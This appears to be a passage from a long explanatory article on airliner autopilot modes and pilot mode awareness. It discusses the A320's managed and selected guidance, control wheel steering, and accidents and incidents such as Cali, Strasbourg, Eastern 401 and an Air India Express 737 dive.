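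Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation* (2020), an article by a former 757 pilot, describes the three levels of automation in Vanderburgh's lecture. At the lowest level, the pilot flies by hand. At the middle level, she uses the autopilot's simpler modes, such as heading select, for a short time. At the highest level, the flight management computer directs the autopilot, perhaps for hours. Vanderburgh advised pilots to step down a level when things go wrong or become complicated.

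If a controller changes the route during a descent, a pilot who immediately starts typing in the new one may lose track of what the aircraft is doing. Under the "step down" rule, she first selects a vertical speed, and a heading if she needs one, so that the aircraft is on a path she has chosen while she enters the new route. If the runway changes at the last minute with the airport in sight, she stops programming and flies by hand. Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA* describes reprogramming computers under time pressure as a particular concern of the seminar.

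#### Evidence for stepping down

Vanderburgh's group attributed 68 per cent of the events it analysed to mismanagement of automation. Air Facts does not explain how the group chose the events or decided what counted as mismanagement. The figure also leaves out flights on which crews programmed a late change without trouble. It supports the claim that American had a problem, but it can't show how much stepping down to a lower level of automation would reduce that problem.

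Aeronautica Civil thought the Cali crew should have gone back to basic radio navigation, and it recommended training pilots to recognise when the computer had become an obstacle. It also pointed to a Thai Airways Airbus A310 that hit a mountain near Kathmandu in July 1992. That crew had also lost track of beacons that were behind the aircraft, and both pilots were working with the flight management computer when they crashed. In both accidents, programming the computer took attention the pilots needed for their charts and their height.

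Setting up a new approach also adds workload, because it takes a series of entries and someone has to check each one.

#### Objections

American was already teaching something very similar before Cali. Its recurrent training had begun telling pilots to use their charts and partly or completely disengage the flight management system when it was making a confusing situation worse. The airline had also used the Kathmandu accident in a recent session that well over 95 per cent of its pilots attended, probably including the crew of flight 965. Aeronautica Civil concluded that warning crews about over-reliance and telling them to turn the automation off was "insufficient". Pilots can follow that advice only if they recognise that they are confused, and those who have lost track of their situation often don't realise it.

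If the crew had switched to heading select before executing the course to R, they could have continued south down the valley while they sorted out the approach. If they had switched two or three minutes later and turned the knob towards the runway, they could have hit the same ridge. By then, a simpler lateral mode would have helped only if they had also levelled off or climbed.

Some emergencies don't start with programming. BCA's *Automation Resource Management*, an article for business pilots, argues that turning off the highest level of automation was not the right answer in some accidents. Its example is Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in February 2009 after a series of circumstances that included a faulty radio altimeter. Switching from the stored route to a simpler autopilot mode would not have fixed the altimeter.

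Hand-flying also has to be safe for the pilot who chooses it. One airline pilot who commented on the Air Facts article thought that stepping down could frighten pilots who were already overloaded and badly out of practice. Another objected that hand-flying with the flight director on does little for basic instrument skills, since the pilot only has to follow its cues. But *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* (Petitt, 2018) suggests that a lack of understanding may be a bigger problem than a loss of flying skill. Cali fits that suggestion better, since the crew did not know how the database stored Rozo, and hand-flying practice would not have taught them.

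Flying instructors still worry about over-reliance on automation. Bender (2025) interviewed four instrument instructors and seven trainee pilots recruited through one American university, and found that the instructors understood the risk and emphasised manual flight. The study was small and did not measure performance, so it offers some evidence of what instructors teach but cannot show whether that teaching prevents accidents.

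Air Facts' second piece of advice deals more directly with the mistake at Cali. Pilots who get used to the keyboard tend to speed up, until a direct-to becomes "direct, enter, enter". The article recommends adding "verify" before the last "enter". This takes a few seconds, and it doesn't depend on pilots noticing that they are confused, because they do it every time.

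## The Airbus A320: a heading change that also changes the descent

Turning to a new heading in the cruise does not change the altitude, but in a descending Airbus A320 it can change how the aircraft descends and how the autothrust controls the engines. This happens because of how Airbus divides the setting of targets between the pilot and the flight management computer.

### Managed and selected guidance

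Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for airline crews, distinguishes two types of guidance. In managed guidance, the flight management computer sets the targets, using the route, speeds and altitude limits the pilots have stored. In selected guidance, the pilot sets the targets with the knobs on the control panel.

The altitude and speed knobs push and pull like the heading knob. According to FlyByWire's *Flight Guidance in the A320*, pushing a knob gives the computer control of its target, if the conditions for managed guidance are met, and pulling it gives the pilot control. The labels in capitals appear on the pilots' mode display.

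| Knob | Pushed: managed | Pulled: selected |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | NAV: follow the stored route | HDG: hold the heading in the window |
| Altitude, descending | DES: follow the computed descent path | OP DES ("open descent"): descend at idle thrust to the altitude in the window |
| Altitude, climbing | CLB: climb within the stored altitude limits | OP CLB ("open climb"): climb to the altitude in the window |
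| Speed | Fly the computed speed | Fly the speed in the window |

A separate knob sets a vertical speed, and pulling it engages a selected mode labelled V/S.

In a managed descent, the aircraft levels off at the altitude in the window or at an altitude restriction stored with the route, whichever it reaches first, according to *FMS General Description*, a Thales manual. FlyByWire's *Vertical Guidance* states that the selected vertical modes ignore stored restrictions.

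Airbus allows pilots to combine managed lateral guidance with selected vertical guidance, so a pilot can follow the stored route while choosing her own rate of descent. She can't do the reverse, because the managed climb and descent modes work only while the lateral mode is managed too.

### One pull, three changes

Suppose the pilot is descending through 16,000 feet on managed guidance, at 360 knots over the ground and 1,500 feet a minute. The controller has cleared her down to 6,000 feet, and she has set that altitude in the altitude window. A waypoint 24 miles ahead must be crossed at 11,000 feet or above. To avoid a cloud, she gets permission to go slightly left of it, dials in the new heading and pulls the knob.

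*Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, a set of training slides for A320 pilots, gives the mode display before and after the pull, and the steps back to a managed descent:

| Pilot's action | Thrust | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet: managed descent | THR IDLE | DES | NAV |
| Pull the heading knob | SPEED | V/S −1500 | HDG |
| Pull the altitude knob | THR IDLE | OP DES | HDG |
| Push the heading knob | THR IDLE | OP DES | NAV |
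| Push the altitude knob | THR IDLE | DES | NAV |

She asked for the change in the roll column, but the other two changes are mode reversions. Managed descent is no longer available, so the autopilot switches to holding the vertical speed the aircraft had when she pulled the knob. The descent feels the same at that moment because the rate has not changed.

In four minutes, the aircraft covers the 24 miles and loses 6,000 feet, so it passes the waypoint at 10,000 feet, 1,000 feet below the restriction. In DES, the autopilot would have levelled off in time or followed a shallower path, but in V/S it will keep descending to the 6,000 feet set in the window. If the restriction still applies on her new heading, she can avoid breaking it by setting 11,000 feet in the window until she is past the waypoint.

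When she pushes the heading knob, the aircraft returns to the stored route but stays in a selected vertical mode, so it still does not follow the restrictions. She also has to push the altitude knob to resume managed descent, which is unavailable until NAV is active, so she has to push the heading knob first. A pilot who checks only that the aircraft is back on the magenta line could miss a restriction further along the arrival.

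Pulling the heading knob in a managed climb changes CLB to OP CLB, which also drops the restrictions, but the engines stay at climb thrust and the thrust column does not change. If the aircraft reaches a gap in the stored route during a managed descent, all three columns change as they do when the pilot pulls the heading knob. An amber message warns the crew 30 seconds beforehand.

#### Why the thrust mode changes

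An aircraft's thrust, speed and rate of descent depend on one another. For the shallow angles that airliners fly:

(thrust − drag) / weight = vertical speed / airspeed + acceleration / *g*

In a descent at idle, the left side is negative and roughly fixed. The elevators can then hold either a chosen speed or a chosen rate of descent, while the other varies. Suppose the A320 in the example is descending at a steady 360 knots and 1,500 feet a minute with the engines at idle, and the pilot selects 1,000 feet a minute. If the thrust stayed at idle, the aircraft would slow by about 16 knots every minute. The autothrust therefore has to control the speed in V/S mode, and the thrust column changes from THR IDLE to SPEED.

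Airbus pairs its modes according to this rule. Either the thrust is fixed and the elevators control the speed, or the elevators control the path and the thrust controls the speed. DES is harder to interpret because it is a path mode, but its thrust label is often THR IDLE, and on the slides the speed may vary by 20 knots either side of its target. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, discusses the problem in *Mode Behavior*, a commentary on a pilot interview. In an ordinary aircraft, idle thrust during a descent means the pilot is controlling speed with pitch, so the label wrongly suggests that DES does the same.

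This can surprise a pilot who wants to get down sooner. In an idle descent with pitch controlling speed, a higher speed target lowers the nose and steepens the descent. In DES, however, the aircraft stays on its computed path, and the autothrust adds power to reach the higher speed.

### Why the descent depends on the route

The rule that managed descent needs a managed route has a good technical reason. The computer plans the descent as a series of heights along the route. Between two restrictions, in simplified form:

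target height = height at the next restriction + slope × distance left to fly

The computer can calculate the distance only while the aircraft follows the route. Once the pilot turns off it, the distance depends on when she decides to come back, which the computer can't predict. The storm detour described earlier added about 10 miles. At 300 feet a mile, a typical descent slope, that changes the correct height by 3,000 feet. If the autopilot stayed in DES, it would follow a descent path calculated for a route the aircraft had left.

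The coupling between pitch and thrust has a similar defence, since it prevents the loss of speed worked out above.

The argument from distance explains why DES has to end when the pilot pulls the heading knob, but it is less useful for deciding what should happen next. The designers could have kept the vertical-speed reversion and added a message that the restrictions no longer applied, or displayed why managed descent was unavailable.

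*A Second Interview Excerpt*, published by Hutchins, includes a pilot's account of a problem caused by a hidden rule. The pilot is flying an assigned heading when the controller clears him to a new altitude. He forgets that he is in heading mode and pushes the altitude knob, which would normally start a managed climb but now has no effect. In his words, "thirty seconds later I wonder why we're not climbing." He then looks at the mode display and realises he should have pulled the knob. Hutchins calls this an "invisible mode dependency".

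The pilot has a different explanation. He says he usually has a good idea of what the automation is doing if he looks at the mode display, but one of his weak points is that he doesn't always look. Both explanations fit the episode. His habit accounts for the half-minute delay, since he would have seen that CLB had not appeared if he had looked straight after pushing the knob. The wrong push itself came from the hidden dependency, because nothing on the altitude knob or in its window showed that the lateral mode had disabled one of the knob's two functions. One interview cannot establish how often this happens, but the slides describe the same rule and warn that pushing the altitude knob first has no effect.

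#### A second link on the same panel

The button that switches the A320's heading knob from heading to track also switches the vertical-speed knob from feet per minute to flight path angle, in degrees. On early A320s, the knob's display window showed −33 for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute and −3.3 for an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is a descent of about 850 feet a minute.

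On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation could not establish exactly what the crew had done, but thought the pilots had probably confused the two vertical modes or set the wrong value. It recommended that the control panel show the two quantities in unambiguous units, and that the target also appear on the pilots' main flight screens. It also wanted the symbols for the two settings to differ more clearly.

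These recommendations kept the link between the lateral and vertical settings and were meant to make its effect visible. That was probably enough for this error, since a pilot who sees "3,300 feet a minute" can recognise that the descent is far too steep. Making the effect visible would help less in Hutchins's example, where the pilot had set the correct altitude and nothing happened.

### A reversion that used an old number

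Reversions to V/S are usually harmless. In an example from the training slides, an aircraft is levelling off at 35,000 feet when the controller clears it to 37,000. The autopilot is in altitude capture, labelled ALT*, so it is following a curve that ends at 35,000 feet. When the pilot sets the higher altitude, that curve no longer leads to the target. The mode reverts to V/S at the aircraft's present rate, perhaps 1,000 feet a minute upwards, and the pilot pushes or pulls the altitude knob to continue the climb. Airbus says such reversions are meant to keep the aircraft on its current trajectory when a newly selected altitude conflicts with the active mode.

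In two cases reported to Airbus, the reversion did the opposite. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes one of them in detail. An A320 was approaching a runway in cloud and was too high because its clearance to descend had come late. The crew had to descend to the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the correct path down to the runway.

1. The aircraft levelled off at 3,000 feet, the altitude in the window. The crew engaged V/S and selected a descent of 2,600 feet a minute.
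2. At about 2,300 feet, the aircraft was still too high above the beam. The crew began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its approach and climbs away. The autopilot stayed on.
3. At about 2,500 feet in the climb, ALT* engaged for the 3,000 feet still in the window. The crew immediately raised the selected altitude to 5,000 feet.
4. The pitch mode reverted to V/S. Its target was the old −2,600 feet a minute, although the aircraft was climbing.
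5. The aircraft reached about 2,950 feet, then began to descend and accelerate. By 2,800 feet, it was descending at 2,600 feet a minute.
6. The pilot flying took over by pulling back on the sidestick. The aircraft got down to 2,100 feet, about 1,400 feet above the ground, before it climbed again.

An aircraft descending at 2,600 feet a minute loses 1,400 feet in about 32 seconds. The crew had taken more than 30 seconds from the reversion, and 24 seconds from the start of the pitch down, to realise that the aircraft was not responding as they expected. They later re-engaged the autopilot and flew a second approach successfully.

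The fault came from combining two functions. In an ordinary reversion, the vertical-speed target matches the aircraft's present vertical speed. Pilots can also dial in a vertical speed or descent angle ahead of time, and the system stores that value for 45 seconds so that they can engage the mode when they need it. If a reversion happened while a value was still stored, the autopilot used it instead of the present vertical speed.

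On older Airbus types, the stored descent rate lasted only 10 seconds. Airbus extended this to 45 seconds so that pilots could prepare for the final descent earlier on certain approaches. But the change also left far more time in which a crew could start a go-around with an old descent rate still stored.

The reversion alerted the pilots with a triple click, a white box around the new mode on the display and flight director bars that flashed for ten seconds. But the display would also have shown V/S after a normal reversion. The pilots had just started a go-around and changed the selected altitude, and to see the danger they had to notice that the number beside V/S was negative.

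Airbus asks crews to monitor the mode display closely and to take over if the aircraft does something unexpected. It is also changing the software in three ways:

- The stored value clears as soon as the pilot engages the mode that uses it. The A330, A340, A350 and A380 already had this change, and Airbus planned it for the A320 family, without a date when it wrote the article.
- The stored value clears when the crew begins a go-around. This was certified on the A350 in December 2022, and Airbus planned to extend it to the A320 family, A330 and A380.
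- Any reversion to V/S uses the aircraft's present vertical speed, whatever value the pilot dialled in earlier. Airbus planned this for the A320 family, A330, A350 and A380.

The third change does most to restore the original purpose of the reversion. It also covers cases in which the aircraft loses an approach mode because, for example, the radio signal fails. A wrong target is harder to notice then, because the aircraft was already descending. None of the three changes removes the link between selecting an altitude and changing the mode, which suggests that the old number contributed more to the danger than the link did.

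### What pilots know about the modes

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, human-factors researchers at Ohio State University, began testing whether airline pilots understood these systems. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), 20 airline pilots flew a scenario in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Sarter and Woods built the scenario around situations known to be troublesome from earlier surveys, incident reports and training observations. They watched how the pilots handled each situation and asked them questions to find out what they knew about the flight management system and whether they could predict its behaviour.

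The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but unusual and time-critical ones exposed gaps in their knowledge of how the modes worked and interacted, and some pilots lost track of what the automation was doing. Similarly, the pilot in Hutchins's interview knew both functions of the altitude knob but forgot the condition that disabled one of them.

In a later study, *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000), Sarter and Woods ran a full-mission simulation with 18 experienced A320 pilots. Mode errors still occurred, and the researchers saw more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable without a direct command. They thought the system's greater autonomy and the coupling between its parts might be responsible. The study did not compare the A320 with an otherwise identical aircraft that lacked the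 coupling, so it could not isolate the coupling's effect.

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a scenario of about an hour in a full simulator. The pilots monitored the basic flight instruments far more than the mode display, and often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at a new label without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

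Those two failures need different remedies. A brighter box or a louder click may help a pilot who did not look, but would do little for one who reads V/S and doesn't know that the stored restrictions no longer apply. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research that found both problems. Pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, although a green box briefly highlighted each one, and some wrongly believed that every vertical navigation mode took its altitude targets from the stored flight plan. Many missed changes are probably harmless because the pilot expected them. The mistaken belief is more worrying because a careful look at the display would not correct it.

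#### The 2013 report and later guidance

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, reviewed accidents, incident reports and observations from normal airline flights, and updated the FAA's 1996 study. The group found that pilots often prevented problems by adapting to circumstances, but that mode confusion and programming errors continued to occur. Some pilots also relied too much on the automation and were reluctant to intervene.

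In the near term, the group recommended better training and procedures for keeping track of the modes. In the longer term, it wanted manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes from the pilot's point of view, give better feedback on mode changes, and design the logic so that pilots could interpret reversions intuitively. These recommendations still allow coupling, because a manufacturer can keep the internal rules that prevent inconsistent commands while giving the pilot fewer combinations to remember.

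Regulators still consider this a problem. *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management* (2023), from Thailand's aviation authority, CAAT, says automation has substantially improved safety but warns that crews can lose track of the active mode. Singapore's authority, CAAS, cites a review of 50 cases in which pilots could not restore the flight path they wanted in time. Like the events Vanderburgh's group analysed, these cases can't show how often crews fail to recover.

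In its briefing note, Airbus asks pilots to predict the result of each action before they touch the panel, then confirm the new modes and targets on their screens and announce them. For a pilot who pulls the heading knob in a descent, this means reading all three columns. If the flight path is in doubt, Airbus, like Vanderburgh, tells her to switch to a simpler level of automation before she reprograms anything. A pilot following this procedure would have noticed the failed push described in Hutchins's interview within seconds. In the go-around, the crew would have had to confirm the target number as well as the mode.

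## Eastern Air Lines 401: steering through the autopilot by hand

To get around a small cloud, a pilot may find it quicker to push on the control wheel than to set a heading with the knob. On some aircraft she can do this without disengaging the autopilot. The FAA's certification guidance describes three designs, which differ in what happens when she lets go.

In control wheel steering, sensors measure how hard the pilot pushes on the wheel, the autopilot converts that force into a change of pitch or bank, and the servos move the control surfaces. When the pilot lets go, the autopilot holds the attitude the aircraft has reached.

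Touch control steering uses a button, usually on the control wheel. While the pilot holds it down, the servos disconnect and she flies with the ordinary controls. The autopilot stays on and keeps its selected modes. When she releases the button, the servos reconnect and the autopilot resumes control from the aircraft's new attitude.

In supervisory override, the pilot pushes on the controls hard enough to overpower the servo, without pressing a button. The autopilot stays engaged throughout and takes over again when she stops pushing.

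| Design | Who flies the path | Do the old modes survive? | On release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control wheel steering | The pilot, through the servos | Usually not, in the axis she steers | The autopilot holds the new pitch or bank |
| Touch control steering | The pilot, with the servos disconnected | Yes | The same modes resume from the new attitude |
| Supervisory override | The pilot, against the servos | Yes | The same modes resume |

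Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute in vertical speed mode, and the pilot has to level off just below another aircraft in level flight. A fast climb towards it could set off a collision warning, so she eases the nose down until she is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute. With touch control steering, the autopilot then keeps the new rate. With supervisory override, it goes back to 2,000 unless she also changes the target. With control wheel steering, it holds the new pitch attitude, and the rate of climb will change if the thrust does.

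Manufacturers don't use the names consistently. According to *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)*, a reference article for pilots, touch control steering is the more common design, found on aircraft from the Cessna 182 to the Embraer 190 airliner, but some makers call it control wheel steering. Many older Boeing 737s have the design in which the servos stay engaged. Garmin's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)* (2026) describes a function that the FAA would call touch control steering. When the pilot holds down the autopilot disconnect button for five seconds, the pitch and roll servos disengage and CW replaces AP on the display.

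### Who is flying in control wheel steering

The FAA calls control wheel steering, in operational terms, "identical to the pilot flying the airplane during manual flight". The pilot controls the path and speed in both cases, and only the machinery that moves the control surfaces differs. The autopilot adds no commands of its own, except perhaps to adjust the trim. The FAA therefore doesn't apply its standards for speed protection and autopilot performance to this mode, unless the manufacturer has built such features into it.

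The difference from altitude hold shows up in where the pitch command comes from. In simplified form:

altitude hold: pitch command = pitch for level flight + *h* × (target altitude − present altitude)

control wheel steering: rate of change of pitch command = *c* × force on the column

If *h* is one degree per 100 feet, an aircraft in altitude hold that has sunk 250 feet gets a command to raise its nose by 2.5 degrees. The second line doesn't contain the altitude, so with no force on the column, the pitch command stays the same however far the aircraft has sunk.

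Small pitch errors can cause trouble. At 170 knots, an aircraft on a path one degree below level descends 300 feet a minute. The FAA advises manufacturers to limit the attitudes a pilot can reach in control wheel steering to those of normal operation, typically 35 degrees of bank and between 20 degrees nose up and 10 degrees nose down, but an aircraft can descend to the ground without coming near those limits.

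The FAA's comparison seems right about responsibility. But a pilot flying by hand has constant reminders that she is doing so, because the aircraft soon wanders if she stops paying attention. In control wheel steering, she can take her hands off and the aircraft will keep its attitude, much as it would in altitude hold. The comparison therefore depends on her knowing which mode she is in.

### A light that stayed dark

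On the evening of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401 left New York for Miami with 163 passengers and 13 crew. The aircraft was a Lockheed L-1011, a three-engined wide-body that had entered service with the airline four months earlier. Most of what is known about the flight comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973).

As the crew prepared to land, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. At 23:34:05 they told the tower they would have to circle. They climbed to 2,000 feet, and a controller directed them west over the Everglades on a clear, moonless night. The first officer flew by hand until 23:36:04, when the captain told him to engage the autopilot.

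The first officer took the light's lens assembly out of the panel, but it jammed when he tried to put it back. At 23:37:08 the captain told the second officer to go down to the electronics bay under the cockpit, where an optical sight gave a direct view of the nose gear. At night the sight needed a lamp in the wheel well, whose switch was on a panel above the captain. The second officer later came back up and said it was "pitch dark". The NTSB did not know whether the captain had tried to turn on the lamp.

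At 23:37:24, the flight data recorder registered a very slight downward acceleration of 0.04 g, which left the aircraft descending at 200 feet a minute. About 30 seconds passed before anyone noticed, and by then the aircraft had lost 100 feet. A nose-up input stopped the descent at about the time the crew turned to a new heading of 270 degrees.

From 23:38:56 the captain and first officer spent more than two minutes discussing the lens assembly and how it might have been inserted incorrectly. Meanwhile, engine power began to decrease in steps, and the aircraft started to descend again. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime sounded in the cockpit because the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or raised the nose.

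About a minute later, the controller's radar display showed the flight at 900 feet. The equipment sometimes showed wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps, and he was also handling five other flights. He did not mention the altitude but asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew replied that they would like to come back, and he cleared them to turn left.

At 23:42:05, during the turn, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Two seconds later he asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet, and the captain exclaimed, "Hey, what's happening here?" At 23:42:12 the aircraft hit the swamp in a 28-degree left bank, nearly 19 miles from the airport.

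The NTSB counted 99 deaths in the crash, of 94 passengers and five crew. Two survivors died of their injuries more than seven days later, bringing the full toll to 101, but federal regulations required the NTSB to class those deaths as "nonfatal". The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011 Eastern Airlines Flight 401, N310EA*, a later account of the accident and its lessons, gives a figure of 112 in its summary. This is probably a mistake, because its main text gives the same 99 deaths and two later ones as the NTSB report.

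The nose gear had been down and locked all along. Both bulbs in the indicator light had burned out.

### How a push could end altitude hold

The lever that engaged the L-1011's autopilot had three positions: off, control wheel steering and command. In command, the autopilot flew the headings, altitudes and routes that the crew selected. Altitude hold was unusual because the crew could engage it in either control wheel steering or command.

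A force of about 15 pounds on the control column, forwards or back, released altitude hold. The pitch half of the autopilot then switched to control wheel steering, while the roll half carried on as before. The lever did not move when this happened, but it dropped from command to control wheel steering if the pilot pushed sideways on the wheel hard enough to release a roll mode. An Airbus A310's autopilot could also disengage on one axis and stay engaged on the others, with fatal results on Aeroflot 593.

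A crew that lost altitude hold this way therefore got no disconnect warning, and the lever could still be in the command position. A light on the panel below the windscreen went out and the label ALT disappeared from each pilot's display, so the crew had to notice that a label was missing, as on Korean Air Lines 007. A certification rule now forbids manufacturers to rely on the position of a switch, such as this lever, to indicate the mode.

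#### Two computers with different thresholds

The aircraft had two autopilots, A and B, each with its own pitch computer. Computer A released altitude hold at 15 pounds and computer B at 20. In July 1972, Lockheed had issued an optional service bulletin to lower the 20-pound threshold to 15.

The captain's display took its labels from computer A and the first officer's from computer B. If autopilot A was flying and the captain leaned on the column with 17 pounds of force, computer A would have released altitude hold, and ALT would have gone out on the captain's side. Computer B would not have registered the push as a release, so the first officer, who was the pilot flying, would still have seen ALT.

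The NTSB concluded that the mismatch was not a critical factor because it believed autopilot B was engaged. With B engaged, only a push of more than 20 pounds could have released altitude hold, and both displays would have changed correctly. But the investigators could not determine which autopilot was on. They relied on testimony from other pilots that a first officer who was flying would probably have chosen B. If the first officer on Flight 401 chose A, his display may have been wrong for the last five minutes of the flight.

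### Why the aircraft went down

Even without altitude hold, the aircraft could have stayed near 2,000 feet for some time if the pitch attitude had remained fixed and the thrust right for level flight. The NTSB attributed the final descent to the power reductions, which began 160 seconds before impact, together with slight nose-down movements of the pitch control.

The throttle movement a pilot makes to lose a few knots has different effects in altitude hold and control wheel steering. If the crew reduces thrust by 1 per cent of the aircraft's weight at 170 knots in altitude hold, the autopilot raises the nose to stay level, and the aircraft slows by about 11 knots a minute. In control wheel steering, the nose stays where it is, so the aircraft slows a little, loses some lift, and settles into a descent of about 170 feet a minute.

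The descent began gently. If the aircraft was at 2,000 feet at the first power reduction, it took 66 seconds to descend the 250 feet that set off the chime, an average of about 230 feet a minute. It then lost another 850 feet in roughly the next minute. At impact, both pilots' instruments showed a descent of about 3,000 feet a minute. The airspeed rose by about 15 knots, which a power reduction alone would not explain, so the nose-down movements must have contributed.

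According to the recorder data, the autopilot's heading select still worked, turning the aircraft to 270 degrees and holding it there. The crew got the turn they had selected, which may have helped to convince them that the autopilot was also holding the altitude.

### What the NTSB found and what it thought likely

Investigators recovered 62 different measurements from the flight data recorder, which was of a new type. They also put the surviving autopilot and autothrottle parts into another L-1011 and flew it. From this they established that the pitch half of the autopilot was in control wheel steering for the last 288 seconds, that the autothrottle was not in use during the final descent, and that the only failure before impact was the two bulbs. They ruled out the autothrottle partly because it moved all three throttles together through one servo, whereas the power on flight 401's three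 engines had come down unevenly.

The recorder could not show why the pitch half was in that mode. Before the jolt at 23:37:24, the movements of the pitch controls fitted either altitude hold or control wheel steering, so the data do not prove that altitude hold was ever on. The NTSB thought the first officer had probably selected altitude hold, as was general practice.

The NTSB also thought it "conceivable" that the captain released altitude hold by accident, by pressing on the column as he turned to speak to the second officer. Its analysis places the jolt at the same moment as his order to go below and check the nose wheel, but the report's timeline puts that order at 23:37:08, 16 seconds before the jolt. He may have still been talking when the jolt occurred.

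The NTSB was more confident about why the throttles had moved. A pilot leaning over to reach the light could have bumped them with an arm, but the board believed that one or both pilots had reduced power on purpose, to bring the speed back to the 160 or 170 knots they wanted. They would have looked at the airspeed indicators and left the altitude to the autopilot. This would explain well why the crew reduced power several times but never raised the nose.

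Some of these inferences became firmer in later retellings. According to the FAA's summary, the NTSB determined that the crash resulted from an unintended autopilot disconnection, but in the body of the same account, the NTSB "speculated" about the push on the column. The NTSB's probable cause, which does not mention the autopilot, is that the crew failed to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes and to notice the descent in time, because the nose gear light had taken all their attention.

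#### The crew's part and the design's part

The evidence for that probable cause is strong. The altimeters, vertical speed indicators and airspeed indicators showed that the aircraft was not in level flight. The captain had engaged the autopilot to reduce the workload, but he never assigned one pilot to watch the aircraft. The NTSB considered whether a brain tumour, discovered after his death, had narrowed his field of view, and concluded that it had not contributed to the crash.

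The early loss of 100 feet was probably the crew's best chance to discover the problem. An aircraft in altitude hold should not have needed a nose-up correction. The first officer also had to set the heading of 270 degrees on the autopilot's control panel, where the altitude light would have been out.

The altitude alerts gave the crew little help. On Eastern's L-1011s, an amber light was meant to flash continuously when the aircraft left its selected altitude, but it did not work below 2,500 feet above the ground. The FAA suggests this may have been to avoid nuisance alerts during visual approaches. A crew holding at 2,000 feet therefore had only a half-second chime. The NTSB found that the crew did not hear the chime, although the voice recording can show only that nobody reacted to it. The NTSB recommended that the light work at all heights.

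Eastern taught its pilots about control wheel steering in training but did not let them use it in regular service, where they had to fly in the command modes. A push on the column could still put the pitch half of the autopilot into control wheel steering. The NTSB concluded that the crew and other L-1011 pilots did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's attitude in this mode. The captain had 280 hours on the type and the first officer 306, probably almost none of them in control wheel steering.

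The accident had its largest effect on training. According to the FAA, it helped bring about crew resource management, which teaches crews to divide tasks and speak up when something looks wrong. United Airlines adopted it first, in 1981, and US airlines must now provide it. If one pilot on flight 401 had been assigned to fly, he would very likely have seen the altimeter reading fall. The FAA also concluded that an accidental mode change has to be obvious to the crew, and the loss of a small label is easy to miss.

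### The same push on a Boeing 737

On 26 May 2010, an Air India Express Boeing 737-800 was cruising at 37,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit to use the toilet. The copilot moved his seat forward and pressed the control column with about 20 pounds of force, according to the *Final Investigation Report on Serious Incident to Airindia Charters Ltd Aircraft* (2010) by India's aviation regulator, the DGCA. The autopilot changed to control wheel steering in pitch and, within another five seconds, in roll.

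Thirteen seconds after the push, the altitude alert sounded again, and this time the pilot heard it. He panicked and pushed the column forward with about 50 pounds of force while the autopilot was trying to return to the selected altitude. The captain returned and pulled back with about 125 pounds, without first taking control in the standard way, so the two men briefly worked against each other. The aircraft levelled off at 30,000 feet. No passengers were hurt because they were all in their seats after dinner.

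The DGCA gave the probable cause as accidental handling of the control column by a copilot who had not been trained to recover with the autopilot engaged. All his simulator practice in dive recovery had been in manual flight. An altitude alert does not indicate that the autopilot has changed mode, so a louder chime would not have helped him.

Boeing later changed the design. In *737 FCC Software change*, a thread on a pilots' forum, Jwscud (2015) asked why the autopilot on new 737s would disengage when a pilot overrode it, when older ones switched to control wheel steering. Another member posted what he presented as Boeing's bulletin, which gave as the reason that crews might not recognise or correctly interpret the automatic switch to control wheel steering. A third said the new design applied to aircraft with Rockwell Collins autopilots delivered from January 2015. This evidence is second-hand,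 but it fits what happened in 2010.

Not everyone on the forum agreed with Boeing. One member wondered how a pilot could miss two blinking yellow lights. Another, who had ended up in the mode by mistake, found the display hard to interpret when things were happening fast. Jwscud would miss the old feature, particularly for slowing the climb with the column when the autopilot began to capture an altitude while still climbing much too fast in busy airspace. He couldn't do this by deselecting altitude capture, because the system doesn't allow it.

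*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), which the FAA lists as active, advises manufacturers that pressure on the column or wheel should not switch an engaged autopilot to control wheel steering unless the autopilot is in a capture mode, such as altitude capture. It gives no reason for this exception. When the pilot lets go, the autopilot should return to the capture mode or to holding the track or heading. A pilot may still select control wheel steering deliberately.

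Altitude hold is not a capture mode, so a new design that follows this advice could not respond to a push on the control column as the L-1011 did. Its autopilot could disengage and set off the warning, or stay engaged and return to the selected altitude when the pilot stopped pushing. The rule on overrides, which the FAA tightened after the crash of China Airlines 140, governs the force needed for each response.

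## Aeroflot 593: the knob and the wheel on one flight

On Eastern 401, a push on the column changed the autopilot's pitch mode. Enough force on the wheel of an Airbus A310 could instead disconnect the autopilot from the ailerons without disengaging it or changing its modes. This happened on Aeroflot flight 593 on the night of 22 March 1994, less than eight minutes after the captain had made the same turn without trouble.

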